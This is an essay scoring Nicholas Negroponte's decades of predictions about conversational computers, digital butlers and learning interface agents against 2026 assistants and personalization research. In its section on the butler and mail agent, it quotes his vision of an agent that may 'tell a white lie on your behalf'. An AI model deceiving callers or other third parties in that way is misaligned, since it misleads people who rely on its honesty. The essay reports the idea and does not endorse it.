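# How Nicholas Negroponte's predictions about intelligent machines and agents turned out

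## What Negroponte predicted, where he said it, and how to score it

Nicholas Negroponte, an American architect and computer researcher, predicted from the late 1960s to the late 1990s that computers would converse with people, learn their habits and carry out tasks for them. He called such software an interface agent and compared it to a butler who has served the same household for years. Today's assistants run on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They do some of what he predicted, so readers can check his forecasts against products in daily use.

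Negroponte studied architecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and earned two degrees there in 1966. He decided early that he would rather make design tools than buildings, because tools "could affect design in a much wider way", he said in an MIT oral-history interview, *Nicholas Negroponte ’66, MAR ’66*. In 1967 he founded MIT's Architecture Machine Group, a laboratory partly funded by the Pentagon that studied how computers might work alongside designers. The Media Lab followed in 1985. He co-founded it with Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, according to Sweeney (2025) in *MIT Media Lab 40th Anniversary*. Negroponte also invested early in the technology magazine *Wired* and wrote a column for it from 1993 to 1998. His bestseller, *Being Digital* (1995), consists mostly of reworked columns.

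### Where the predictions are

His forecasts are spread over several decades of books, talks and journalism:

- 1969: a paper on machines that would help architects design.
- 1970: *The Architecture Machine*, a book about a computer that would come to know the person working with it.
- Mid-1970s: *Soft Architecture Machines*, its sequel, with a section on machine intelligence.
- 1976: a funding proposal for a multimedia system. Its central forecast, according to Grossman, in *He's the man they call the digital Nostradamus*, a newspaper profile from the time of *Being Digital*, was that broadcasting, publishing and computing would converge by 2000.
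- 1984: a two-hour talk at the first TED (Technology, Entertainment, Design) conference, in Monterey, California.
- 1989: forecasts about speech as the main way of using a computer.
- 1991: "Products and Services for Computer Networks", an article in *Scientific American*.
- 1993 to 1998: the *Wired* columns. His own index, Negroponte's *WIRED Columns*, lists 66 of them, including two on speech and one on "digital butlers" from 1994 and one on agents from March 1995.
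- 1995: *Being Digital*, the fullest statement of his views and the source of most of the forecasts that people still quote.
- 2014: a talk for TED's thirtieth anniversary, in which he looked back and added one new prediction.

### Why scoring them is hard

Many of the predictions people now credit to Negroponte were demonstrations. When he spoke in 1984, he had fifteen years of research to draw on, and he showed the audience things his laboratory had already built. The touchscreen already existed, though it must have looked like the future to anyone who had never seen one. The only open question was whether anyone else would want it.

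Wishes cause a different problem because nothing that happens can prove them wrong. "My dream for the interface is that computers will be more like people," Negroponte wrote in *Being Digital*, in a passage that Elon University keeps in its collection of early internet predictions. In the same passage, he forecast that "agent-based interfaces" would become the dominant means by which people and computers communicate, but he gave no date.

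When a prediction has no date, the verdict depends on when the critic writes. Mumbrella's *14 years on, Negroponte was right about most things* found that *Being Digital* had held up well. PopMatters' *Been Digital*, written about fifteen years after the book, listed the book's prediction of voice commands among those that "seem foolish now". Apple put a voice assistant on the iPhone soon afterwards, in 2011.

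Negroponte was also in a position to make his own forecasts come true. He told the news agency AAP that the best way to predict the future is to invent it, in an interview that SBS News ran as *Visionary's dream of true world wide web*. Grossman reported that companies supplied 75 to 80 per cent of the Media Lab's funding, and that its sixty-odd sponsors got the first chance to exploit the results. A firm that liked one of his forecasts could pay for the prototype and then sell the product. One Laptop per Child, his project to supply cheap computers to children in poor countries, is an extreme case. TED lists it among the things he foresaw in 1984, and he founded it himself in 2005.

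Negroponte liked to say, "If I'm wrong, it's only for 10 minutes." Lateness matters more than that to anyone who has to plan around a forecast, so it needs a grade of its own. The five grades are:

- Met: the thing he described came into ordinary use by the date he gave. If he gave no date, it is enough that people ordinarily use it at the end of 2026.
- Met late: it came into ordinary use, but after his date.
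- Partly met: a substantial part of what he described is in ordinary use and another substantial part is not.
- Not met: his date passed and the thing has still not arrived. An undated claim falls here if the thing does not exist or exists only in laboratories.
- Too vague to score: no outcome could count against the claim.

A demonstration or a wish gets no grade unless he attached a claim about the future to it.

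### The 1984 TED talk

The talk most often cited as proof of his foresight is a good test case. TED has published about 25 minutes of it as Negroponte's *5 predictions, from 1984*. TED gave it that title long after the talk. TheTVDB's *Nicholas Negroponte* (2016), a television database entry, dates the video's release to March 2008, the year after the first iPhone. TED's description credits him with predicting CD-ROMs, web interfaces, service kiosks, the iPhone's touchscreen and One Laptop per Child. An independent catalogue of talks has the same video under *Nicholas Negroponte*, with the label "four predictions about the future (three of them correct)", although the list that follows has five.

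In the video he spends most of his time on four projects, beginning with the use of fingers for input. People thought fingers were too blunt to point with, he says, but a user who touches the screen and then rolls the fingertip slightly can move a cursor very accurately. Nobody has to pick up a finger before using it, whereas a typist who wants the mouse has to find it, wiggle it to locate the cursor, move the cursor and press a button. He adds that people have ten fingers and shows a slide of ten-finger input, then tells the audience that the slide is fake because his group had never worked out how to do it.

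About six years earlier, the group had built a screen that sensed pressure. Friction between the finger and the glass spoiled the drawing, so the researchers measured the force and used it as another input. An anvil on the screen could take a hard push to move, while a ping-pong ball shot away at a touch. The military paid for the work with a general in mind, who would have to push harder to move an aircraft carrier than a small boat. Someone sat on the device during an office move, and by 1984 only a film of it remained.

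Negroponte next shows a repair manual for a car transmission, stored on a video disc. The table of contents is a picture of the transmission, and its parts light up as the reader rubs a finger across them. The reader can touch a chapter's text to open it, touch a red word to get its definition, and play a film of the repair while the matching text lights up. Negroponte also wanted books to branch to suit the reader, as a good teacher chooses an explanation to suit a student's way of thinking. A cookbook that ends a recipe with "Cook until done" could give an ordinary cook a temperature and a time, and could take a beginner through opening the oven door. The manual gave more detail when the reader touched it, but it did not adapt to the reader by itself.

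The other two projects were also under way or finished. In Senegal, children were learning to program personal computers, and within two days one girl had written a program that drew the pattern of her hair. Similar trials were running in Pakistan and Colombia. The teleconferencing system was older ("that was a while ago", he says). His group had been asked to link five people at five sites so that each felt the other four were in the room. They moulded screens in the shape of each person's face, projected video onto them, and made the plastic heads turn when the real ones did. The heads sat in the same order round every table, so when two people turned to talk to each other, everyone else saw it.

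Very little of the video is prediction. In the clearest forecast, near the start, he says that people will use television screens "or their equivalents" for electronic books, which he presents as a common belief that he mostly shares. The forecast has no date, but it counts as met because e-readers and tablets are now everywhere. Towards the end he says the key to the future of computers in education is when a computer "means something to a child", which is too vague to score. He says almost nothing about agents. The closest he comes is describing a book that would suit its explanations to the reader, and no software in the video acts on anyone's behalf.

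Later accounts are much more generous. NPR's *What Predictions From 1984 Came True?* (2013) credited him with e-readers, face-to-face teleconferencing and the iPhone's touchscreen. *MIT All-Stars Shine at TED's 30th* (Eich, 2014) credited him with tablet computing and online shopping. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tech Visionary Nicholas Negroponte Talks About the Future of Education* kept most of TED's list but replaced web interfaces with teleconferencing. Shopping and kiosks do not appear in the published video, though they may have come up in the rest of the two hours.

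The boldest claim about the accuracy of Negroponte's predictions aired on American public radio in September 2013. In *Predicting Touch Screens And Tablets, In 1984*, Raz said that Negroponte had made "an astounding number of predictions" and that they "all came true". The broadcast cut between the 1984 recording and Steve Jobs introducing the iPhone in 2007, and both men pointed out that people have ten fingers. The clip of Negroponte stops just before he admits that the ten-finger slide is a fake.

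The talk does not support Raz's claim. Touchscreens did spread, and Negroponte deserves credit for backing them when other researchers were publishing reasons they would fail. Pressure sensing did not become common. Apple added a form of it to the iPhone in 2015 and dropped it within a few years. Video calls are routine, but they show flat faces in a grid, and few callers would say the others seem physically present. If his teleconferencing brief had been a forecast, it would rate as partly met.

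### A billion users by 2000

A claim with a number and a date is a better test of Negroponte's timing. In *Prime Time Is My Time*, a chapter of *Being Digital* (1995), he wrote, "My guess is that 1 billion people will be connected by the year 2000." He put the number of users in 1994 at 20 to 30 million, so his guess required growth of roughly 80 to 90 per cent a year for six years.

His stated reason was that the internet was spreading beyond North America. Argentina, Iran, Peru and Egypt were among the countries where the number of connected machines was growing fastest in late 1994, and in each it had more than doubled in three months. This is weak support for a world total, since a country with very few machines can double its count by adding only a few. Earlier in the same chapter, he had also warned that the number of machines was a poor guide to the number of users.

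The futurist John Naisbitt also said in 1995 that there "could be" a billion users by 2000, according to Elon University. In *Nicholas Negroponte*, an interview conducted by modem, Lasica (1995) asked Negroponte why a fifth of humanity would be online within five years when so many people could not afford basic necessities. Negroponte did not answer that question. In March 1999 he repeated his forecast of a billion users at a conference in Boston, specifying the end of 2000. He said market researchers were underestimating developing countries, according to InternetNews's *Developing Countries To Spur Innovation In E-Commerce, Says Negroponte* (1999).

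The official count comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Numbering cyberspace* (2001) estimated that there were 315 million internet users at the end of 2000, about 5 per cent of the world's population. Fewer than 2 per cent of people in developing countries were online. The agency later revised its figures upwards. *Trends Abroad*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives a series based on ITU data, with 399 million users in 2000 and 965 million in 2005. The 2005 figure fits ITU (2010), which reported that the number of users had doubled in five years and would pass two billion by the end of 2010.

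I grade this prediction "met late" because it came true about five years after the date Negroponte named. On that date, the actual figure was at most two-fifths of what he had predicted. He was right about where the growth would come from, though it took longer than he thought. By 2015, the ITU counted 3.2 billion users, two billion of them in developing countries.

### How he judges his own record

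In his 2014 talk *A 30-year history of the future*, Negroponte reviewed his TED appearances. "I've been to the future," he told the audience, explaining that he had often predicted something would happen in ten years and then seen the ten years pass. He clearly enjoyed a 1995 *Newsweek* article by Clifford Stoll that had mocked his prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He also described Backseat Driver, a student's doctoral project that gave drivers spoken directions. MIT's patent office had advised against patenting it because the liabilities looked too large.

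These are fair points, but he chose them himself, and he did not mention the billion users. He was harder on the industry than on himself. He called some of the new internet-connected household devices "tragically pathetic" because their makers had merely moved the oven's control panel onto a phone. He wanted an oven that would recognise a chicken and cook it the way he liked. So by his own account, as of 2014 nobody had delivered a kind of machine intelligence he had long been asking for. His new forecast was that within thirty years people would learn English, or Shakespeare, by swallowing a pill.

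In interviews he has been more modest about how he made his predictions. He told AAP that the Media Lab's researchers worked on things for so long that "you can extrapolate them", though he had not expected the lab to move into biotechnology. In late 2024, for the thirtieth anniversary of *Being Digital*, Corporate Board Member asked him why he had got so much right, in *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*. He answered that he had been "describing where I was living at the time", and recalled MIT's president remarking on how little in the book was new. That explanation fits the 1984 talk well, but it fits agents less well, because his laboratory could not simply film them and show them as finished products.

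The same interviewer asked Negroponte how the semi-autonomous agents he had written about in 1995 would change people's lives. Negroponte talked about how much easier his mobile phone had made arranging to meet people. He agreed that artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, was on its way. He had never opened ChatGPT, the chatbot that had brought language models to a mass public two years earlier.

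## Talking with computers: speech, sight and meaning

ChatGPT answers ordinary sentences, typed or spoken. Negroponte had been forecasting such machines since 1969, when many people still gave computers instructions on punched cards. In *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines*, he asked his readers to "consider speaking with a machine that sees you". He wrote that the idea was foolish or frightening in the culture of the day, but that "to our children it will be an ordinary occurrence". At the time, his own group was trying to get a computer to recognise simple block models.

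By 1989 he was making more specific claims. According to the trade news service Tech Monitor, he told an audience at SIGGRAPH, the main conference on computer graphics, that people would communicate with computers mainly by speech. By 2000, he said, people would stop using a mouse to look for stored documents and would ask the computer for them aloud, as an executive then asked a secretary over the speakerphone.

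Tebbutt (1989), in *Nicholas Negroponte on the computer as a theatrical experience*, reported another forecast from a talk at about the same time. Negroponte said that within ten years a theatrical metaphor would replace the desktop metaphor, which arranges the screen like an office desk with files and a wastebasket. Speech, animation and a "society of intelligent agents" would fill the computer with small characters, including electronic maids, secretaries, butlers and drivers, waiting for someone to give them a job.

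Negroponte came back to the subject in *Wired* with "Talking to Computers" in February 1994 and "Talking with Computers" a month later. Then, in a passage of *Being Digital* collected by Elon University, he wrote that a computer should tell "Kissinger" from "kissing her" by understanding the meaning, since the two sound so similar. He complained that people carried the whole burden of making themselves understood to computers, and predicted that this would change.

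### Why he backed speech

Negroponte's reasons were mostly practical. As Tebbutt reported them, a person can speak to a computer from across the room or in the dark, and a microphone and loudspeaker take up far less space than a keyboard and screen. Tone of voice also carries information that the words leave out. His colleague Schmandt added in *Voice Communication with Computers* that almost everyone can speak and listen, while typing takes practice.

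Cars were his favourite example in the 1989 talk. Twelve companies were working on navigation systems, and "they're all doing it wrong", he said, because they all put a display between the front seats. He said a driver needed something like a passenger good with maps, who would give directions and warn of junctions and hazards while the driver watched the road.

He also recalled that, about ten years earlier, his team had found that speech recognition got worse when stress changed a speaker's voice, which usually happened when funders came to see the research. One student programmed the computer to wait for a pause and say "uh-huh". Speakers relaxed, and accuracy rose sharply. The software was no better at understanding speech, so the gain came entirely from the speakers. Tebbutt gives no figures for the improvement. In *Voice Interaction*, Schmandt (1982) similarly concluded from the laboratory's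 other work that any feedback gives speakers confidence that the machine is hearing them and a reason to carry on.

Negroponte thought specialists in speech recognition would never have discovered this. He said they were interested in transcription, the conversion of sound into correct text, and did not care about communication. He also wanted computers to see. When a typist's hands left the keyboard, the computer of 1989 could not detect whether the typist had paused briefly or left for the weekend.

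### Put-That-There

His group had already built a system that treated speech as communication. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described a room the size of a small office, where a person sat facing a wall-sized screen and gave orders by talking and pointing. The user wore a microphone and a small plastic cube strapped to one wrist. Coils in the cube picked up a magnetic field from a nearby transmitter, which let the computer work out where the arm was pointing. A white cross on the screen marked the spot.

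A recogniser made by the Japanese company NEC handled the speech. It could store up to 120 words, and the user had to train it by saying each one in advance. It accepted sentences of up to five words, with no pauses between them, and responded in about a third of a second.

To make a shape, the user pointed at the screen and said "Create a blue square there." The program took the colour and shape from the words, and the place from the position of the cross when the user said "there". The user could therefore stop halfway through the sentence to choose a spot. For "Put that there", the program read the cross's position twice, first to identify the object and then to find its destination, so a user could move something without knowing what it was called.

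Users could also name things. Someone who pointed at a square and said "Call that", then "the calendar", added a new entry to the vocabulary. The recogniser needed a short pause between the two phrases to switch from recognising words to learning one. Users tended to pause there anyway, because they were waiting for the square to fade briefly, which showed that the program had selected it.

Schmandt and Hulteen (1982), in *The Intelligent Voice-Interactive Interface*, described a later version with ships on a map of the Caribbean. They assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate and looked for ways to fill in the words it missed. If the recogniser caught only "blue oil tanker" and the map had no such ship, the program treated the words as a request to create one. Otherwise it asked "What command?" If several ships fitted a description, it asked "Which one?" These questions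 invited very short answers, which helped because the recogniser made fewer mistakes with a word spoken alone than with words spoken together.

The conversation worked because users could make only a few kinds of request, and the programmers had worked out in advance what each could mean. A user could create, move, recolour, copy, name or delete a ship, or ask where it was. Schmandt acknowledged that the same grammar would not suit another application. Nobody could have extended the method by hand to everything people might want to say.

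### How computers came to handle conversation

In 1952 a machine at Bell Labs could recognise spoken digits by comparing them with stored sound patterns. The recogniser in Put-That-There still used pattern matching, which fails when two phrases sound alike. Tebbutt's example was "grey tape" and "great ape".

Statistical recognition deals with such cases by combining two estimates. For each possible string of words, the software estimates how likely those words are to produce the sound it has received, and how likely people are to say those words at all. It then picks the string for which the product of the two is highest:

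P(sound | words) × P(words)

"Grey tape" and "great ape" sound almost the same, so the software chooses between them by how likely each is to follow the preceding words. After "a roll of", people say "grey tape" far more often. The software learns this by counting word sequences in large collections of text, without having to be told what tape is.

In 1997 Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial dictation program that did not need pauses between words, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Speak up, dear. Your computer is listening*. Before then, a speech expert told Salon (1999), dictation was so tedious that only disabled people who had no alternative used it. *Let's Talk!* (Gross, Judge and colleagues, 1998) put the accuracy of IBM's programs above 95 per cent. Less controlled speech was harder to transcribe. An automatic transcript of a 1999 television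 newscast was 85 per cent accurate, according to the timeline in *Wired 2000 Demos*, so roughly one word in seven was wrong.

Negroponte had misjudged where progress would come from. Researchers working on transcription produced the method that made speech usable, without giving computers any grasp of meaning. The Philippine Star's *Speech recognition systems are amazing* (2004) reported that statistical models could tell "to", "two" and "too" apart, though nobody had programmed computers to understand words as people do. Schmandt and Hulteen had also been too pessimistic in expecting that hardware would never come close to the human ear. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, about the same as that of professional transcribers.

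He was right about the other half of his complaint. A program that types "Kissinger" correctly still cannot answer a question about him. Apple's Siri, which arrived on the iPhone in 2011, sent speech to remote servers running software trained on enormous amounts of data, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon released their own assistants. People used them for timers, weather, music and phone calls. These assistants mostly matched each request to one of a fixed set of functions, as Put-That-There had done with a much smaller set.

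Language models removed that restriction. The recognisers of the 1990s typically used only the previous word or two, which was enough to recognise "Kissinger" after "Henry" but little help with "he remembered Kissinger". A language model can use the whole conversation. If the previous question was about the Vietnam peace talks, it will favour "Kissinger". It uses the same context to work out what "he" refers to and what the speaker wants to know. Since 2024, some models have also taken in sound without first converting it to text, so a speaker's tone can affect the reply.

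### How the forecasts turned out

The "Kissinger" forecast counts as met. Negroponte asked for a computer that would use the meaning of a sentence when the sound was not enough, and people now use such software every day. Philosophers still disagree about whether language models understand anything, but the forecast did not require settling that question.

His 1969 forecast has partly come true. Speaking to a machine is now ordinary, though it did not become common until the children of 1969 were in their forties. Since December 2024, ChatGPT has been able to receive live video from a phone's camera during a spoken conversation, but few people regularly talk to a computer with a camera on them.

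The prediction that speech would be the main channel has also partly come true. People mainly use smart speakers by talking to them, and they often use phones that way in cars. But most people still operate their phones and computers with their fingers, and many type even to assistants that accept speech.

Schmandt's chapter gave some of the reasons in 1985. Listening is slower than reading, and it happens in order. A voice has to recite ten options that a screen could show at once, and the listener may have forgotten the first by the time it reaches the last. Voice commands can also disturb other people. Hackaday's *Be Careful What You Ask For* (2025) suggested that a room full of workers could avoid this with a "cone of silence" over each desk, or with silent speech, which it described as mostly science fiction.

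Reliability also matters, and average accuracy can hide the failures that annoy people most. Schmandt wrote in 1982 that a recogniser with 95 per cent accuracy might be barely useful if it kept missing one important word. A reader commenting on OSnews, a technology site, gave a similar reason for never using Siri, even for a shopping list, saying that if it failed three times in ten, unlocking the phone was easier. Another reader replied that spoken commands remove a huge barrier for people who cannot easily use a mouse or see a screen. These are only two opinions, but they suggest why some people have come to depend on speech while for most it remains optional.

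Negroponte's forecast about documents has partly come true, though long after 2000. His example was a secretary who could find a letter from Professor Spence when the boss asked for one from "that Spencer fellow at Imperial". A software assistant with access to someone's mail can now handle that sort of request, but people usually type it rather than say it.

Negroponte's prediction of a theatre of agents has not come true. The ten years he allowed for it ended in 1999, and computers still show files and folders in 2026. Microsoft added an animated paperclip to its Office software in 1997 to offer help, but it irritated so many users that the company switched it off by default in 2001.

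Negroponte was much more accurate about car navigation. As he predicted, spoken directions are now standard in cars and on phones, and his own laboratory's Backseat Driver was an early example. The displays he objected to remain, evidently because drivers want a map as well as a voice.

*Being Digital* makes one more claim about speech, which was wrong. Negroponte wrote, in a passage kept by Elon University, that the digital marketplace would be real "but only if" talking to a computer became as easy as talking to another person. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, and shoppers typed and clicked for sixteen years before Siri appeared.

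### Rooms that sense people, and Weiser's objection

Negroponte also wanted buildings to sense their occupants. In *Digital Fables and Foibles*, a chapter of *Being Digital*, Negroponte (1995) complained that even a thermostat measures the temperature of the wall, not whether anyone feels cold. Future rooms would detect that someone had sat down to eat, gone to sleep or taken the dog for a walk. A phone would never ring in an empty house. The nearest doorknob might say "Excuse me, madam" if the owner was at home and the digital butler decided to put the call through.

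In remarks reported by The Independent, Negroponte said a doorknob could recognise its owner's fingerprints, sign for parcels, and let the dog back in while keeping out "the other nine dogs following it".

This forecast has partly come true. Shops sell fingerprint locks, thermostats that detect movement and watches that detect sleep, but few homes combine such devices well enough to track what everyone in them is doing. Mobile phones solved the problem of the empty house more simply, because people carried them.

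Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at the research centre Xerox PARC, also wanted computers throughout the home and office. He called the idea ubiquitous computing, and he thought interface agents were the wrong way to do it. In an article for Scientific American (1991), he had already objected to machines that made the screen a "demanding focus of attention". In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (1992), a talk he gave on the same day that Negroponte spoke, Weiser argued against the butler. He said the best tools go unnoticed, like the electric motors in a car or a pencil while someone is writing.

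Weiser illustrated the difference with an aircraft cockpit. An agent would act as a co-pilot, calling out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser instead wanted the cockpit to keep the pilot constantly aware of the surrounding airspace, so that flying into another plane would be as unlikely as walking into a wall. He called the importance of voice recognition a myth and said voice "may help a little, sometimes". He also complained that people could say nothing to a computer that they could not type. That is still true, but it matters less now that computers can respond to almost any typed request.

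Weiser also doubted that a computer should resemble a person. "Are airplanes like birds, typewriters like pens, alphabets like mouths, cars like horses?" he asked in a January 1994 article quoted by OSnews. He argued that people constantly misunderstand each other, and that even two people have to work to cooperate smoothly. He thought a computer that required conversation or a relationship would take up too much of its owner's attention.

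Negroponte answered in *Being Digital* without naming him. He wrote that some people presented ubiquitous computing as the opposite of interface agents, but that the two were "one and the same". Computers were already part of everyday life, in airline reservations, shop tills and messages, and they would increasingly be connected. If an early flight was late, they could reset the alarm clock and notify the car service without the sleeping traveller noticing.

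Weiser had conceded part of this in 1992. His list of weaknesses in his own position included the remark that "a good butler is also invisible", and he accepted that agents might be better at filtering information and controlling who could reach a person. Negroponte's phone that rings only when it should is an example. The two visions are compatible when the software acts quietly on what it senses, but Weiser would not have wanted an object such as the doorknob to start a conversation.

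## Machines that know their user

To work out of sight like a butler, a machine must already know what its user wants. Negroponte first described how a machine might learn this in 1969, in the same paper where he imagined speaking with a machine that sees. The paper previews his book *The Architecture Machine*, published the next year.

Negroponte called computers "formidable clerks". He complained that most research on computer-aided design only helped architects work faster with methods that were not working. He wanted a machine that would spend 24 hours a day learning to work with one particular architect.

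### The learning machine of 1969

The machine would have five parts, which are easiest to understand by following one request through them. For example, an architect might ask for a parking layout for a block of flats on a steep site. Negroponte named parking as a recurring problem in architecture.

The heuristic part goes first, using rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing the best answer. If the machine has never dealt with a steep car park, it tries whatever worked on problems that look similar. Negroponte expected this part to have almost no rules when it reached the office and to learn them from the architect. A language model also applies general rules to new problems, but it has already learned many of them from other people's text, and one architect's conversations do not normally change the network.

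After several such requests, rote memory takes over, storing each situation with a response and reusing that response when the situation returns. Some assistants can now do something similar by searching a user's old conversations. However, the search finds only what people said, so it will not show which layout worked unless the user mentioned it.

By the twentieth car park, the layout has become a habit. The machine's conditioning part produces it at once, without searching the memory, much as Pavlov's dog responded to a familiar signal. If the habit stops working, it fades and another part of the machine handles the problem. The closest equivalent in a current assistant is a stored preference, such as a liking for ramps on the north side. The software loads it into every conversation, even after it has stopped being useful.

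The reward selector only selects from actions the machine has already taken, choosing those that pleased a teacher. The teacher could be the architect, the residents or a supervising program. Developers do something similar when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Because many people make these comparisons, the language model learns what pleases people in general, whereas Negroponte's machine would have learned mainly what pleased its own architect.

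Finally, when the parking rules change, the machine has to forget the old ones. Negroponte wanted information to lose importance exponentially, by the same fraction in each period, until it disappeared. Users can delete an assistant's stored memories, and some assistants revise them automatically. But facts that a network learned in training do not fade with age. An assistant may keep using the old parking rules until its developers retrain it or it looks up the new ones.

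A telephone line would connect the office machine to a larger "parent machine", which would hold product catalogues, zoning laws and population figures. The office machine would call it for extra computing power, for information, or to exchange messages with other architects and their machines. Cloud computing has a similar layout, except that in Negroponte's design the office machine would do the learning and the remote machine would hold the reference material. Today's leading assistants keep nearly everything on remote servers, including their data about each user.

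Negroponte's list of parts is still mostly right. He was wrong to think that a machine that started with almost no knowledge could become useful by learning from one person. Assistants became useful after developers trained them on text by millions of people, and the information they have about each user is a small addition to that training.

### URBAN 5 and SEEK

Negroponte had already found out how hard it was to build a machine that adapted. In 1966 he began work on URBAN 5, a design program sponsored by IBM and MIT. It checked an architect's design for conflicts with stated requirements, using only what the architect had explicitly told it. According to *Misfits and architecture machines*, an essay on his early work, he judged it a failure because it could not adapt and its dialogue was too primitive. URBAN 5 showed that a machine can check someone's stated requirements and still be far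 from knowing that person. It never tried to infer wishes from behaviour, so it could not show whether a machine can do so.

*The Architecture Machine* set a much higher standard. Negroponte wrote that the dialogue between designer and machine would be "so intimate—even exclusive" that it would produce ideas neither could have reached alone. He also argued that the machine needed intelligence because any design rule was unreliable when applied without regard to context. His group later built a computer with a robot arm, drawing tablets and a camera on wheels. By 1975 he was complaining that the group spent too much time on better hardware and fancier graphics and was putting off the question of what intelligence is.

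The robot arm was tried in public in 1970, in an exhibition called *Software* at the Jewish Museum in New York. The exhibit, SEEK, was a transparent pen of small blocks with gerbils living among them. When the gerbils knocked the blocks about, the arm rebuilt the arrangement to match what its programmers believed the gerbils wanted.

The exhibition's curator presented SEEK as a way of learning how people adjust to a changing environment. *New York commentary* (Studio International, 1970) argued that it was really a test of how the computer adjusted when its surroundings changed. That seems the better description. The computer had a record of where the blocks should be and could detect that one had moved, but the block's new position didn't show whether a gerbil had pushed it to make a nest or simply bumped into it.

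The animals also had no way to signal that the computer had guessed wrong. In *Terms and Conditions* (2019), an interview with Negroponte, Nick Axel said the hoped-for dialogue between animals and computer had failed and quoted the historian Molly Wright Steenson's remark that SEEK "tended to kill the gerbils". Negroponte did not address this. SEEK showed that a machine can track behaviour accurately without identifying its purpose.

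### The butler and the mail agent

By the 1990s Negroponte was describing the learning machine as a butler. In a passage of *Being Digital* archived by Elon University, the butler answers the phone, recognises the callers, interrupts his employer only when appropriate and "may even tell a white lie on your behalf". To do this, an agent needs to know about the task and about the person in relation to it: "your taste, your inclinations, your acquaintances".

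In another passage in Elon University's collection, Negroponte wrote that a questionnaire would not give an agent this knowledge of its user. He compared the agent to an estate agent, who learns a buyer's taste from their reactions to one house after another. He wrote that mail, news and telephone agents would also have to learn this way over time.

The news agent had the largest job. It would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and "construct a personalized summary" (*Less Is More*, OBS's online edition of the chapter, 1995). Negroponte called the result The Daily Me, and it would mix the headlines with small stories about the reader's acquaintances, tomorrow's meetings and places the reader was about to visit. In his 1994 *Wired* column, archived by Elon University, he guessed that on a working morning people would rather pay $10 for ten such pages than $1 for a hundred ordinary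 ones.

Negroponte said these agents were "buildable", and his colleague Pattie Maes was building them at the Media Lab. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) credited his 1970 book as one source of the idea. They rejected two existing ways of building them. One made users write the agent's rules, which took more skill and effort than most people would put in. The other made engineers enter everything the agent needed to know, and that knowledge stayed fixed while the user's habits changed.

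Their mail agent recorded each time its user filed, deleted or answered a message, along with features of the message such as its sender, its recipients and the keywords in its subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent looked for the most similar ones in its memory, giving most weight to the features that had best predicted the user's actions. If the sender usually determined the folder, for example, the sender counted heavily.

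Suppose the five closest messages include four that the user filed, at distances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from the new message, and one that the user deleted, at a distance of 1. The agent scores each action by dividing 1 by each distance and adding up the results. Filing scores 2.5 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7.5 and deleting scores 1, so the agent predicts filing. It then works out how confident to be:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × n/N

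Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest message with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of close messages with that action. d₂ and n₂ are the same measures for messages with any other action. N is the number of messages the agent consulted, and n is how many of them were close enough to count. If the agent consulted five messages and all were close enough, the confidence is (1 − 0.1 ÷ 1) × 5/5 = 0.9.

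The user set two confidence thresholds for each action. The agent made a suggestion above the "tell-me" threshold and acted without asking above the higher "do-it" threshold. A cautious user could set the "do-it" threshold very high for deleting messages and lower for filing them. If the agent was wrong, it stored the correct action as a new example. The user could also train it by making up a message and dragging it to the right folder. When its memory was full, the agent discarded its oldest example, a simple version of the forgetting that Negroponte had asked for in 1969.

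Because the agent kept whole examples, it could explain a suggestion by pointing to earlier messages that the user had treated the same way, which is a more reliable explanation than most language models can give for their output.

Maes and Kozierok had tested the mail agent only on simulated users. They also ran seven calendar agents on several months' worth of simulated meeting requests. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they assigned low confidence to nearly all of their wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that real people are less consistent. In a 1995 *Wired* interview kept by Elon University, Maes said she suspected that her mail system would become a product within two years. In 2010, Google released Priority Inbox, which ranks messages partly by what the user opens and answers.

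### Recommendations and memory

An agent that learns by watching one person starts out useless and can never suggest anything that person has not already done. Maes's group got round both problems by using other people's preferences. The 1995 MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* described two of the group's services, HOMR for music and Webhound for web pages. New users filled in a survey of their tastes. The software compared users with each other, whereas the mail agent had compared messages. It found the people whose answers were most similar to the new user's, the "nearest neighbors", and recommended what they liked.

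This method, collaborative filtering, spread much faster than the digital butler. Online shops, video services and social networks now use its descendants, which learn from clicks and viewing time and do not need a survey. They can predict what someone will watch next without storing the kind of knowledge a butler would have of that person. Negroponte had expected an agent to learn from long acquaintance with one user, but recommendation works because the software learns from a great many.

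Assistants with memory are closer to his idea. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that lasts between conversations in 2024, and Claude and Gemini also have one. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of such memories, these assistants usually take facts and preferences from past conversations and insert the same list at the start of each new one. The information is kept in that list, and the network itself does not change.

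Two groups of researchers have tested how well the notes work. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users with 1,300 preferences between them. Some preferences were stated plainly, while others emerged gradually as the user described experiences over several conversations. The researchers added unrelated conversation, up to about 245,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then asked seven models, including GPT-5, for advice. The models followed preferences much less well as the history grew longer and the hints became less direct. They also had trouble inferring new preferences from old ones, such as that a user who likes natural cosmetics might also like natural cleaning products.

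Earlier tests may have overstated how well models can tell what suits a user. Guo and colleagues found that models scored well above chance when choosing among four possible answers, but closer to chance when shown one answer and asked whether it suited the user. Guo and colleagues suspected that the models had been picking the odd one out of the four.

A good butler also knows when a preference does not apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on this, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, using 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference suited only one. When the models wrote their own replies, both replies suited their situations in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. In 71 to 92 per cent, the model used the preference both times.

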